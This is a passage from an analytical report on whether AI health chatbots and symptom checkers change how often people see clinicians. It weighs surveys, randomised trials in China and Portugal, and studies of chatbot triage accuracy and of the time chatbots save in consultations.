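| GP or nurse phones first (ESTEEM) | Fewer GP visits, more contacts in total | Strong: randomised trial | Nurses followed triage software; GPs used their own judgement |
| Telephone first | Fewer visits, more calls, perhaps more GP time | Moderate: before and after | No, GPs used their own judgement |
| NHS Direct | Slightly fewer out-of-hours GP calls | Moderate: partly controlled | Somewhat: nurses with software |
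| NHS 111 | No fall, slightly more ambulance incidents | Moderate: comparison areas | Yes |
| Self-care handbooks | A fall in one trial, no change in another | Strong designs, conflicting results | Depends on the book |
| Health knowledge | More people see a doctor | Weak: survey | No adviser |
| Broadband | More caesareans; visits not measured | Moderate: natural experiment | No adviser |
| Patients who are doctors | Total visits not measured | Moderate: matched records | No adviser |
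| Internet Doctor | Fewer doctor contacts, more calls to nurses | Strong: randomised trial | Sent people who needed treatment to a nurse line |
| Other symptom checkers | Unclear | Weak: mostly self-reports | Usually |

ESTEEM's costs allow an estimate of how many added visits would cancel out a chatbot's savings. Suppose the chatbot gave advice as good as the GPs' on the phone and took no clinician's time. It would then save the health service about £13 for each user who would otherwise have asked for an appointment, and cost it about £75 for each user who would otherwise have stayed at home but now goes.

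In the example where 250 of 1,000 users would have seen a clinician anyway, the chatbot saves about £3,300. The cost of seeing 44 new patients would cancel that saving, an added-referral rate of 6% among the 750 users who would otherwise have stayed at home. If the chatbot did only as well as the nurses, the saving would be smaller, and 22 new patients, or 3%, would cancel it. A chatbot as cautious as the one at Sutter would recommend care to 86% of users. If it gave that advice equally often to the 750, and one in ten of those advised to seek care did so, their visits would cost more than £3,300.

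## Whether people who ask AI go on to see a clinician

Since late 2025, several organisations have surveyed people about whether an AI's advice changed their plans to see a doctor. These surveys cover far more people than the studies that track patients, but none had a comparison group, and most asked only about skipped visits or only about added ones.

### What people say they did

Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025 for West Health, a group of non-profit health organisations. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports that 14% of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days said that, because of its advice, they had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen".

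That wording is close to what we need for the diversion rate, because it covers what people would have done without AI. But the 14% is a share of all recent users, and the diversion rate is a share of only those who would have seen a clinician. If half of the users would have seen one that month, the diversion rate is 28%, and if a quarter would have, it is 56%.

Two other figures from the survey look wrong. West Health says that 84% of recent users still saw a provider, but only about 19% of Americans have contact with a physician in an average month. The 84% probably includes everyone who answered "no" to the question about skipped visits, whether or not they saw anyone. Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit, but West Health says about 66 million have used AI for health, so the 14% who skipped a visit would be about 9 million.

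Some users weren't going to see a doctor anyway. In the same survey, 14% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit and 16% because they couldn't get access to a provider. But 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, which may have led some of them to a clinician. The published results don't show how many people saw a clinician they otherwise wouldn't have seen.

In Britain, King's College London analysed a March 2026 survey of over 2,000 people. Pharmacy Business' *One in seven prefer consulting AI chatbots to seeing doctor* reports that 15% of respondents had consulted a chatbot instead of arranging a GP appointment. About a fifth of this group, or 3% of all respondents, said they had decided against a consultation after reading the chatbot's advice. The rest may have wanted to see a GP but settled for the chatbot, or may never have intended to go. Nearly a quarter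 of the group said they turned to a chatbot because of long waits. If they stopped waiting for a GP, other patients probably took the appointments.

Other polls show how many people use AI but not what they do next. In a KFF poll from late February 2026, about eight in ten adults had gone to a health professional for information in the past year, and about three in ten had gone to AI. These figures can't show whether people see clinicians less often, because someone who went from four visits a year to three would still be among the eight in ten. PBS nevertheless reads such figures as a sign that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking care.

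Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. Use of chatbots for health falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. Older people see doctors more often, so AI has so far had the least chance to affect the patients who take up the most clinician time.

The highest figure for added visits comes from Oshi Health, a company that provides digestive care. In its survey of 285 people who use AI for digestive problems, 69% had either moved an appointment earlier or booked one they otherwise wouldn't have, according to Winfield Courier's *AI Health Advice Prompts 69% to Schedule or Expedite GI Specialty Care* (2026). Only the new bookings count as added referrals, and the survey doesn't separate them. TechTarget's *As patients rely on AI for medical advice, will bots replace care?* reports a similarly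 combined figure from a survey by the consulting firm EY, in which 56% of respondents had requested a medical service because of information from AI or "would consider" doing so.

### Why 37 against 30 is not a fall of seven visits

In May 2026, the insurance marketplace eHealth asked whether AI health advice had led people to get care or not to get it. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) reports that, of people who used AI for health, 37% said the advice led them not to get care, 30% said it led them to get care, 27% said it changed nothing, and 6% said they changed something about care they were already receiving.

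Some people may have made the same choice without AI, so subtracting one group from the other doesn't show that AI removes seven visits for every 100 users. Someone who never meant to see a doctor and was told by a chatbot not to bother could truthfully say that the advice led them not to get care, even though it prevented no visit. Some of the 30 may have already planned to go and received advice that matched their plan.

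We can still put limits on the change in visits. Suppose 100 users, with one symptom each, all did what they told the survey. Then the 30 saw a clinician, the 37 stayed at home, and AI didn't change the number of visits among the other 33. The change in visits is therefore 30 minus the number of people in the first two groups who would have gone without AI. That number depends on *s*, the share of all users who would have seen a clinician without AI.

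| Users who would have gone without AI (*s*) | Change in visits per 100 users |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 to 30 more |
| 25% | 5 to 30 more |
| 45% | Between 15 fewer and 18 more |
| 66% | 3 to 36 fewer |

The same survey answers therefore imply more visits if fewer than 30% of users would have seen a clinician anyway, and fewer visits if more than 63% would have. About a quarter of symptom episodes lead to a visit, but about two thirds of Americans who consider seeking care go. We can't tell from the survey which group AI users resemble.

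If the AI's effect did not depend on people's earlier plans, the diversion rate would be 37%, the added-referral rate would be 30%, and visits would rise whenever *s* was below 45%. Both rates are probably too high, because people who plan to see a doctor tend to be sicker, so the AI should refer them more often than it refers others.

The gap between 37% and 30% may also be due to chance. eHealth surveyed 1,000 adults, and 49% of those with insurance had used AI for medical advice, so perhaps 500 people answered this question. With a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 points. The respondents may also be unusual, since 82% said they trust AI's advice, compared with 33% in the Gallup survey.

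### What people plan to do after the advice

Developers of symptom checkers can ask users about their plans on the spot, so the answers don't rely on memory. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free website, from January to August 2025. Visitors could fill in a questionnaire or talk to a chatbot. Both used the same medical reasoning engine, and the chatbot added a language model to hold the conversation.

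The table gives the share of respondents who said they would follow the advice exactly.

| Advice | Chatbot | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Look after yourself | 85% | 62% |
| See a doctor | 28% | 32% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 31% | 33% |
| Go to an emergency department | 24% | 11% |
| Call an ambulance | 12% | 5% |

Users of both tools accepted reassurance far more readily than warnings, as callers to NHS 111 seemed to. But the chatbot rarely offered reassurance, telling only 12% of the users who answered the survey to look after themselves.

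Despite the low figures for warnings, some people who didn't follow them may still have planned to see a clinician. Someone told to go to an emergency department who decided to see a GP instead counts as not following the advice, but that may still be an added visit. Many of those told to look after themselves had probably meant to do that anyway.

The comparison between the tools is weak because 31% of chatbot users answered the survey and only 6% of questionnaire users did. Chatbot users were also more likely to give up before getting any advice. All four researchers worked for Symptomate's developer, Infermedica.

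An earlier Infermedica study suggests how many more people AI could send to a clinician. Gellert, Kabat-Karabon and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection*, looked at 12,101 Symptomate users whose answers pointed strongly to a heart attack, stroke, pneumonia or one of two other emergencies. Before the assessment, 38.5% had planned to do nothing or recover at home, and only 8% had planned to seek emergency care. However, nobody examined these users, and 58% were aged 18 to 29, when heart attacks and strokes are rare, so some of the results were probably false alarms.

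### Following users in Portugal

The best study of what people went on to do comes from CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, which put the symptom checker Ada in its app. Between November 2023 and October 2024, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, asked adults about their plans before and after an Ada assessment. They then searched CUF's records for the next 14 days and emailed people who didn't appear in them.

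Of the 1,338 people who gave their plans before and after the assessment, 1,073 initially planned to see a clinician, 168 were unsure, and 97 planned to manage at home or ask a pharmacist. After the assessment, 59 of those 97 had changed their minds, but 59 other people had switched to one of those options, so the total stayed at 97.

Only 37 people in the whole sample went from a definite plan to being unsure, so at least 22 of the 59 who gave up on home care must have decided to see a clinician. This puts the added-referral rate for plans between 23% and 61%. The diversion rate was 5.5% if all 59 people who switched to home care had planned to see a clinician, and lower if some had been unsure.

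The records suggest an even stronger push towards care. Of the 717 people whose plans and later care are known, 55 had planned to stay at home. Of those 55, 46 (84%) saw a clinician. At most 7% of those who had planned to see a clinician stayed at home.

But the outcome is unknown for 749 of the 1,470 participants, who had no CUF visit on record and didn't reply to the email. People who stay at home leave no record of a visit, so they would all be in this group unless they replied. The share of participants who got care could be anywhere from 46%, if all 749 stayed at home, to 97%, if they all went elsewhere. About 80% had planned to get care, so the study is compatible with either a large fall in visits or a sizeable rise.

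The participants were also unusually inclined to seek care, because taking part required sharing their report with a CUF doctor, which someone planning to manage at home has little reason to do. Among all 16,158 people who completed an assessment, the share planning to manage at home rose from 13.7% to 16.9%. That suggests a small reduction in visits, though some of the people who changed their plans may have been unsure beforehand.

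Primary care visits were 2.6 times as common as people had planned, and specialist visits were 40% less common than planned. The app offered video consultations and same-day appointments as well as AI advice, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the easy booking. Some people would also have changed their plans without any help, because their symptoms got better or worse.

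In the study by Cotte and colleagues, 37 of the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department chose something less urgent. But 93 people who had planned something else went to one, so emergency visits were 58% more common than planned. Doctors rated 95 of 132 emergency visits as appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who hadn't intended to go. Most of the researchers worked for Ada's developer or for CUF, which sells appointments.

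### How good is the advice?

Symptom checkers ask a fixed kind of question, but most people who use a general chatbot have to decide what to mention. In a randomised trial, Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues tested how well this works (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever sources they liked.

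People using an AI chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases and identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports Bean's account of two people who described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote "the worst headache I've ever had", and the AI told that person to go to an emergency department. The other left the phrase out, and the AI suggested taking aspirin and staying at home.

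Riddle also describes a study in which Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and other researchers tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They found that it treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised textbook emergencies but did worse when the danger depended on how a condition would develop, and it often overestimated or underestimated how long a patient could wait.

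OpenAI objected that the Mount Sinai test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT, and that Bean and colleagues had tested an older version whose problems the company had since addressed. The second objection is reasonable, because GPT-4o, the version tested, came out in 2024. In Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, says the latest GPT-5 models generally refer emergencies correctly. But a better model still won't have the missing headache description unless it asks the right questions, which newer models may well do.

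Marvin Kopka, a psychologist and medical informatician, has compared the accuracy and consistency of several versions of ChatGPT. In *Studie* (2026), an interview published in October by the German health insurer AOK, he warned that ChatGPT's answers still had shortcomings.

Kopka also worked on a randomised trial, cited by Cotte and colleagues, in which people judged the urgency of invented cases with and without a symptom checker. They recognised 13% of the cases that needed no doctor on their own and 37% with the tool, which didn't make them more likely to miss serious cases. People changed their minds about urgency 27% of the time after using the symptom checker and 17% after using a general-purpose language model.

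Tests with invented cases exaggerate how many visits good advice could prevent, so the 13% alone is weak evidence that it could prevent a great many. People reading about an invented illness can recommend a doctor without having to go. A real visit takes a morning, and most people with everyday symptoms stay at home.

### Errors that change the timing of care

An AI that underestimates an emergency doesn't necessarily reduce visits. In the Mount Sinai test, an answer counted as a mistake if it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, which could still mean seeing a doctor. Suppose five people with a dangerous complication of diabetes follow a chatbot's advice to see their GP the next day, and the GP sends them to hospital. They still make five emergency visits, a day late, plus five extra GP visits. They are also sicker when they reach hospital and may need longer stays.

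If a chatbot tells five seriously ill people to stay at home, the number of visits falls at first. A study that followed them for two days might count five avoided visits, but a study that followed them for a month would probably find that all five had been admitted to hospital or died.

False alarms can also lead people to go to an emergency department instead of the GP they had planned to see. Each still makes one visit, but it usually involves more staff and more tests. The total number of visits may not reveal a shift towards urgent care like the one in Portugal.

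Timing affects clinicians' workload even when the total number of visits stays the same. If ten people move next month's appointments to this week, the total over the two months doesn't change, but this week's queue gets longer.

### Rough values for the two rates

The table collects the estimates that bear on the two rates.

| Evidence | Diversion rate | Added-referral rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
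| Gallup survey | 28% to 56% | No figure | Assumes that a quarter to a half of users would have gone |
| eHealth survey | About 37% | About 30% | Assumes that the AI's effect was unrelated to earlier plans |
| Portugal, plans | At most 5.5% | 23% to 61% | Most participants wanted care |
| Portugal, later care | At most 7% | About 84% | No information on half of participants |

If a quarter of users would have seen a clinician anyway, visits rise when the added-referral rate is more than a third of the diversion rate. That threshold is 12% at a diversion rate of 37%, and 19% at a diversion rate of 56%. Every added-referral estimate in the table is higher than both. At the eHealth rates, AI would remove 92 visits and add 225 for every 1,000 questions, a net rise of about 130.

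The evidence therefore leans weakly towards more visits when people ask about everyday symptoms. The estimates of added referrals rely on people's memories or on patients who were already close to seeking care. Someone who idly asks about a sore knee is probably much harder to persuade to see a doctor. If only one in ten such people went because of the answer, a diversion rate of 37% would be enough to reduce total visits slightly.

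For people who were already considering a visit, the evidence leans toward fewer visits. If two thirds of them would otherwise have gone, visits rise only if the added-referral rate is more than about twice the diversion rate. The eHealth rates don't meet that condition, though the Portuguese ones do.

Even a net rise of 130 visits per 1,000 questions would be hard to spot in national figures. About 40 million American adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. If each asked one such question a month, they would add about 5 million visits a month. American adults make roughly 175 million visits a month, if they see doctors as often as the adults whose insurance claims Mafi and colleagues studied. The rise would be about 3%, and a shortage of appointments could hide it.

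### The missing experiment

Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, told Axios that the question about AI advice is "without it, what would you have done?" Researchers can answer that by giving AI to a random half of a general population and recording all the care both halves use.

Most published research on health chatbots doesn't measure whether users go on to see a clinician. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025. Only 149 studied how people used or viewed chatbots, and the median number of participants in those studies was 101. Most of the evidence came from researchers grading chatbots' answers or from people describing their own attitudes and use.

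Several randomised trials are under way or complete, but they start too late or stop too early:

- Chen (2025), in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, registered a trial that gives patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before an outpatient visit. Like the Sichuan trial by Chen and colleagues, it begins with people who have already decided to see a doctor.
- Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* compares people who use an AI with people who use a search engine. The cases are invented, so nobody seeks care afterwards.
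- Chan and Cutler (2026), in *AI as Doctors*, ask people online how much money they would want in exchange for using an AI instead of visiting a doctor. This measures what people say they would choose, including how their choice depends on waiting times and on whether the AI can prescribe.

A study of 98 Boston patients, described in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, also began after the patients had made their appointments. It can show whether an AI's suggested diagnosis agrees with the doctor's, but not whether people who ask an AI go on to see a doctor.

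One reason for the gap is that free chatbots are widely available, so researchers can't keep a control group from using them. They could instead encourage a random half of an insurer's members to use one, for example by offering a good medical chatbot and sending reminders, and analyse the results as the Oregon researchers did with the insurance lottery.

A trial that encouraged one group to use AI would need a very large sample. Suppose people average 7.9 visits a year, with a standard deviation of 10. If everyone in one group used AI and nobody in the other did, the trial would need about 10,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change in visits. If encouragement raised AI use by only 20 percentage points, the difference in visits between the groups would be a fifth as large, and the trial would need 25 times as many people, or about 250,000 per group. A large insurer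 could run a trial that size, since it already has the claims.

Insurance claims alone would give the net change in visits but not the diversion and added-referral rates. To estimate those, researchers would have to ask people in both groups whether they planned to see a clinician, as soon as a symptom began and before anyone consulted the AI. Comparing the two groups' visits among people who had planned to see a clinician would give the diversion rate, and the same comparison among those who hadn't would give the added-referral rate. The records would also need to include messages, phone calls and visits outside the insurer's network. They would have to cover at least several months so that postponed visits weren't counted as prevented.

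## How AI advice changes the visit and what follows it

Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom see a doctor anyway, but the advice can still change clinicians' work. For example, a patient who has read that tingling fingers may call for a nerve test might ask for one, which staff would then have to carry out. The best evidence on this comes from a Chinese hospital where researchers offered a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of patients before their appointments.

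### A chatbot between the booking and the appointment

Chen and colleagues ran their trial from 2 June to 3 July 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan. Patients there book specialists directly, with no family doctor to advise them first, and a visit lasts about nine minutes. The average patient was 45, and 44% were farmers.

The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the trial to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. When patients booked online with an exposed doctor, the researchers sent a random half of them a chatbot link. Exposed doctors had 5,828 visits from patients with access to the chatbot and 5,838 from patients without it, and unexposed doctors had 6,010 visits.

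The first two groups saw the same doctors, so comparing them shows the effect of offering patients a chatbot. The third group shows whether doctors who saw chatbot users began treating their other patients differently, which would have distorted that comparison. There was no sign of this, as patients without access got much the same care whether or not their doctors had seen chatbot users.

Patients received the chatbot link about a day before the visit, on average, and used it before 17% of visits. Younger people, men, employees and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. Nobody told the doctors about the experiment, but 81% of the users who answered a survey said they had mentioned the chatbot to their doctor.

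### Warnings about medicines but not about tests

Two thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Patients mentioned tests in 9% of messages and ordinary medicines in 11%, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies. The table shows what those replies contained.

| Subject of the reply | Recommended without any caution | Included a caution |
|---|---|---|
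| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Ordinary medicines | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 90.8% |

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability. A patient harmed by a recommended drug might sue the developer, whereas the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary scan. They sent the same opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but they recommended medicines without caution 10% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers argue that caution based only on medical evidence would not vary so much between models.

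The argument is plausible, but part of that range comes from how the researchers classified replies. They counted "the doctor may prescribe..." as a recommendation without caution, and GPT-4o often used such phrases. A careful doctor would also warn patients about antibiotics more than about blood tests, because drugs have side effects and most tests do little physical harm.

### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

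The second column of the table shows how often each outcome occurred across all visits to exposed doctors. The last two columns give the effects in percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
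| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Another visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

Care changed in the direction of the advice. The results for prescriptions and tests are statistically strong. The result for return visits is marginal and could easily be due to chance once the researchers allow for similarities among patients of the same doctor. They also counted only returns to the same hospital.

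Average spending was 206 yuan per visit, and offering patients the chatbot lowered it by 0.5 yuan (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15 yuan to a rise of 14). Patients spent about 7 yuan less on medicines and 6 yuan more on tests, though the increase for tests was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The chatbot seems to have changed what patients spent money on, but total spending could still have risen or fallen by as much as 7%.

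These figures don't show whether patients were better off. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so part of the drop was probably good for patients, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed.

The offer raised testing by 9.4 points among doctors who said they found patients' outside medical knowledge very helpful, but by only 0.7 points among the others. This suggests that patients asked for tests and receptive doctors agreed. If doctors had ordered tests mainly to protect themselves against better-informed patients, we would expect more of the increase to come from doctors who disliked such patients.

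The fall in prescriptions of traditional medicine was concentrated among doctors who had prescribed the most of it. Their habits or beliefs are a likelier explanation than their income, because pay at this hospital doesn't depend on drug sales. Where doctors do gain from what they prescribe, health economists often suspect supplier-induced demand, meaning care that patients use because the provider recommends it for the provider's own benefit. A chatbot could reduce such care by making patients harder to persuade.

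### From the offer to the people who used it

The effects in the last column are nearly six times as large as those in the column before because the researchers divided the effect of the offer by the share of patients who used the chatbot (17%), as the Oregon researchers did. For testing, the result is about 16 points (2.7 / 0.17). The researchers assume that the link made no difference to patients who ignored it.

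A 27-point fall in prescriptions is surprisingly large, given that four fifths of the conversations were one question and one reply. The hospital also sent patients a separate message encouraging them to use the chatbot. If that message led some of them to prepare in other ways, dividing by 17% exaggerates the chatbot's own effect.

The estimates also apply only to the kind of people who took up the offer. The older patients who mostly ignored it might ask for fewer tests or might already get most of the tests they need.

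### Later visits

Medical advice could change how often people see doctors long after the visit it was meant for, so Chen and colleagues followed the patients of exposed doctors from October to December 2025. About 46% returned to the hospital in that period, and patients averaged 1.24 visits each. Patients offered the chatbot made 0.01 fewer visits on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 fewer to 0.08 more.

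There is no sign that the offer changed later use, but the effect on the users themselves is less certain. Dividing by 17% again gives an interval from about 0.6 fewer visits per user to 0.5 more, which includes changes of more than a third in either direction.

The drop in prescriptions had disappeared by then, but later visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though this difference is also marginal. If it is real, it may be because some patients kept using other AI tools, or because the extra tests in June found conditions that needed monitoring. In the second case, a chatbot's effect on workload would last well beyond one visit.

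The trial can't measure the diversion rate or the added-referral rate, because everyone in it had already booked. But few people cancelled because of the chatbot. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments with the exposed doctors, and the share was about the same with and without access. People who have booked and paid for an appointment the next day are probably hard to divert, so this is weak evidence about people who are still deciding whether to book.

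### Better-prepared patients who trust the doctor less

After the visit, 84.5% of patients with access said they would fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with about 90% of those without. Patients with access were also less likely to say that communication had gone very smoothly. They were somewhat less likely to be very satisfied, though that difference could be due to chance. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with access were less likely to respond, so the groups may not be comparable.

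Hospital records don't show the same drop in compliance. Patients with access were about as likely as the others to buy the medicines their doctor prescribed and complete the tests. They may have been more sceptical of the doctor without acting on it, or they may not have followed advice that the records don't cover, such as how long to keep taking a drug.

Doctors had a better impression of these visits. Among exposed doctors, 25% said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19% of unexposed doctors, and 37% said communication was very smooth, compared with 31%. But exposed doctors were less likely to call their patients very compliant. Nearly all the doctors answered, but there were only 171, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

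Visits should be shorter when patients describe their symptoms clearly and longer when they question the prescription. Chen and colleagues report no effect on the length of visits, so we don't know which mattered more.

A rough calculation shows why that gap matters. For every 1,000 visits with access to the chatbot, there were 12 fewer return visits and 27 more visits that included tests. At nine minutes each, the fewer return visits would save doctors 108 minutes. That would exceed the time spent on the extra tests only if the tests at each visit took less than four minutes of staff time in total, including doing and reading any scan. But 170 of the 1,000 patients used the chatbot, and a two-minute change in the length of each of their visits would add or save 340 minutes, more than three times the saving from fewer return visits.

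### When the doctor gets a report

In Sichuan, the doctors learned only what patients chose to tell them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a chatbot that interviews the patient and writes a report for the specialist. The report covers the patient's history and suggests up to three diagnoses, with tests to consider. The trial included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China, and the researchers recruited most of the patients in waiting rooms.

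Researchers randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. Staff help made no detectable difference. The table compares patients who used the chatbot alone with those who didn't use it.

| Average minutes per patient | Usual care | Chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Patient talks to the chatbot | 0 | 3.51 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.07 | 0.25 |
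| Consultation | 4.41 | 3.14 |
| Specialist's total time | 4.48 | 3.39 |

The consultation was 29% shorter, and the specialist's total time, including reading the report, fell by 24%. This is strong evidence that AI can shorten a visit, because the researchers assigned patients at random and took the times from electronic records.

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) points out that part of the work moved to patients, who spent 6.7 minutes instead of 4.4, counting both the chat and the consultation. The extra time matters little to someone who would otherwise sit in a waiting room for half an hour, but it would matter more to people who find typing or reading difficult.

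Basu also notes that nobody checked whether patients came back more often or whether the shorter consultations missed anything. There is little time to cut from a four-minute consultation. Each one saved the specialist 1.09 minutes, and a return visit would take about 3.4 minutes, so the saving would disappear only if the shorter consultations led roughly one patient in three to make an extra visit. A missed diagnosis that led to a hospital stay would take up far more time than a return visit.

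The specialists seem to have used the time they saved to see more patients, with little change in their hours. Those in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, 15% more than the 24.8 seen by similar colleagues outside it (95% confidence interval 3% to 27%). This comparison wasn't randomised, and doctors can adjust their own pace. If two thirds of the patients had used the chatbot, the most the design allowed, specialists in the trial would have spent about 107 minutes per shift on consultations and reports. Their colleagues would have spent about 111 minutes, if they took as long per patient as the specialists in the trial did in usual care.

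Unlike the chatbot in Sichuan, this one had no detectable effect on how many tests or treatments doctors ordered. Tao and colleagues checked the notes of 876 patients, too few to detect a rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of visits with a test. They would probably have detected a rise of 16 points, the estimate for users in Sichuan, although many notes were incomplete. The results may differ because a specialist can ignore a list of suggested tests more easily than refuse a patient who expects a scan.

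### Longer visits and better-prepared patients

Most American appointments are much longer than four minutes, and doctors may use the time a chatbot saves for other parts of the same visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, with 98 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. The patients described their problem to AMIE up to five days beforehand, and it gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss. Their doctors received the transcript and a summary. This is the study that Hits Radio reported.

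Doctors returned surveys on 60 of the visits. For 16 of those visits, they hadn't had a chance to read the AI's material beforehand. For the other 44, they said the material had helped them prepare for 75% and had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, doctors said they spent less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them, giving advice and planning treatment. That may be better care, but it doesn't free time for other patients.

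Some doctors found the transcripts inefficient because they arrived outside the time set aside for preparation, so the doctors reviewed the same patient more than once. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records system, so this problem may be fixable.

AMIE ranked the eventual diagnosis first for 56% of patients and among its top seven suggestions for 90%. For a patient with one illness, all but one of the suggestions on a long list are wrong, and each may lead to a question or a test. Hits Radio describes a patient who became anxious after AMIE listed cancer as a possibility. AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which neither patients nor their doctors saw. Independent doctors rated these plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinic's, but less practical and cost-effective. This is weak evidence that following them would have meant more work.

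The study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't set out to measure how long visits took. A doctor watched every chat live and spoke to the patient afterwards, which probably took more clinician time than AMIE could have saved. Hits Radio reports that the researchers called for studies of doctors' workload.

Google also ran a larger, randomised study of a chatbot that prepares patients for a visit but sends nothing to the doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations with 802 American adults. Some used a chatbot that led them through a fixed series of steps, including what to expect at the visit and which questions to ask first. The others used the same underlying model with only basic instructions.

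After the conversation, 74% of those who used the structured chatbot said they felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% of the others, and 81% said they felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67%. Both groups used AI, so the study shows the benefit of the structure but not whether preparing with a chatbot is better than preparing without one.

Tan and colleagues didn't measure workload or the length of visits, and the effect could go either way. A patient with five questions may need more time than one with two, but she may also be less likely to send a message the next day about something she forgot. *More than Decision Support* (2026), which includes patients' diaries from China, describes a woman with gum disease who used a chatbot to prepare three questions about a dental crown. Questions like these take a doctor a minute or two to answer, which is a lot in a four-minute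 consultation but easy to fit into a twenty-minute one.

### A device that takes over daily decisions

The studies so far cover a single visit. People with a chronic illness make medical decisions every day, so automating those decisions could have a larger effect on how much they need a clinician. *Complements or Substitutes?* (Rashidi, Ugolini and Fiorentini, 2026) studies automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. A sensor measures the patient's blood sugar, and an algorithm adjusts the insulin from a pump. Patients still have to give themselves insulin for meals and respond to alarms.

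The device could reduce visits because it does some of the work of adjusting doses. It also creates work, since patients need training and doctors have a detailed new record to interpret. Rashidi and colleagues describe the balance with a formula, which for a given cost of clinicians' time amounts to

new clinical work ÷ old clinical work = (new tasks ÷ old tasks) × (new cost ÷ old cost)^(1 − *ε*)

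The tasks are those that still need a clinician, and the cost is what it takes to reach a given level of blood sugar control. The elasticity *ε* measures how much more control patients and doctors aim for when that cost falls. The last term works like the earlier formula for clinicians' hours, so a lower cost adds clinical work only if *ε* is greater than 1. But new tasks can add work even when *ε* is small. Suppose the device takes over 3 of 10 clinical tasks and creates 5 new ones, leaving 12, and the cost of control falls by 20%. If *ε* is 0.2, the work added by the extra tasks almost exactly offsets the work saved by the lower cost.

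To see which effect was larger in practice, the researchers used the records of 1,608 patients at four public clinics in northern Italy, 283 of whom got the device. Doctors decide who gets it and often choose patients whose blood sugar is badly controlled. The researchers therefore tried to match each new user with patients who didn't yet have the device but were of the same sex and had a similar age, test results and complications. They found matches for 181 users.

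In the six months before they got the device, 55.2% of these users saw a diabetes specialist at least once. The researchers estimate that the device raised the probability of seeing a specialist in a half-year by 16.3 percentage points six months after adoption (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 30.4) and by 39.3 points after two years (12.1 to 66.5).

Much of that increase depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the device. Future users' visits had already been falling compared with those of the matched patients, and the researchers assume that this decline would have continued in a straight line. Without that assumption, the estimated increase in the likelihood of seeing a specialist after two years is only 12.3 points. The other 27 points are the further decline that the researchers think the device prevented.

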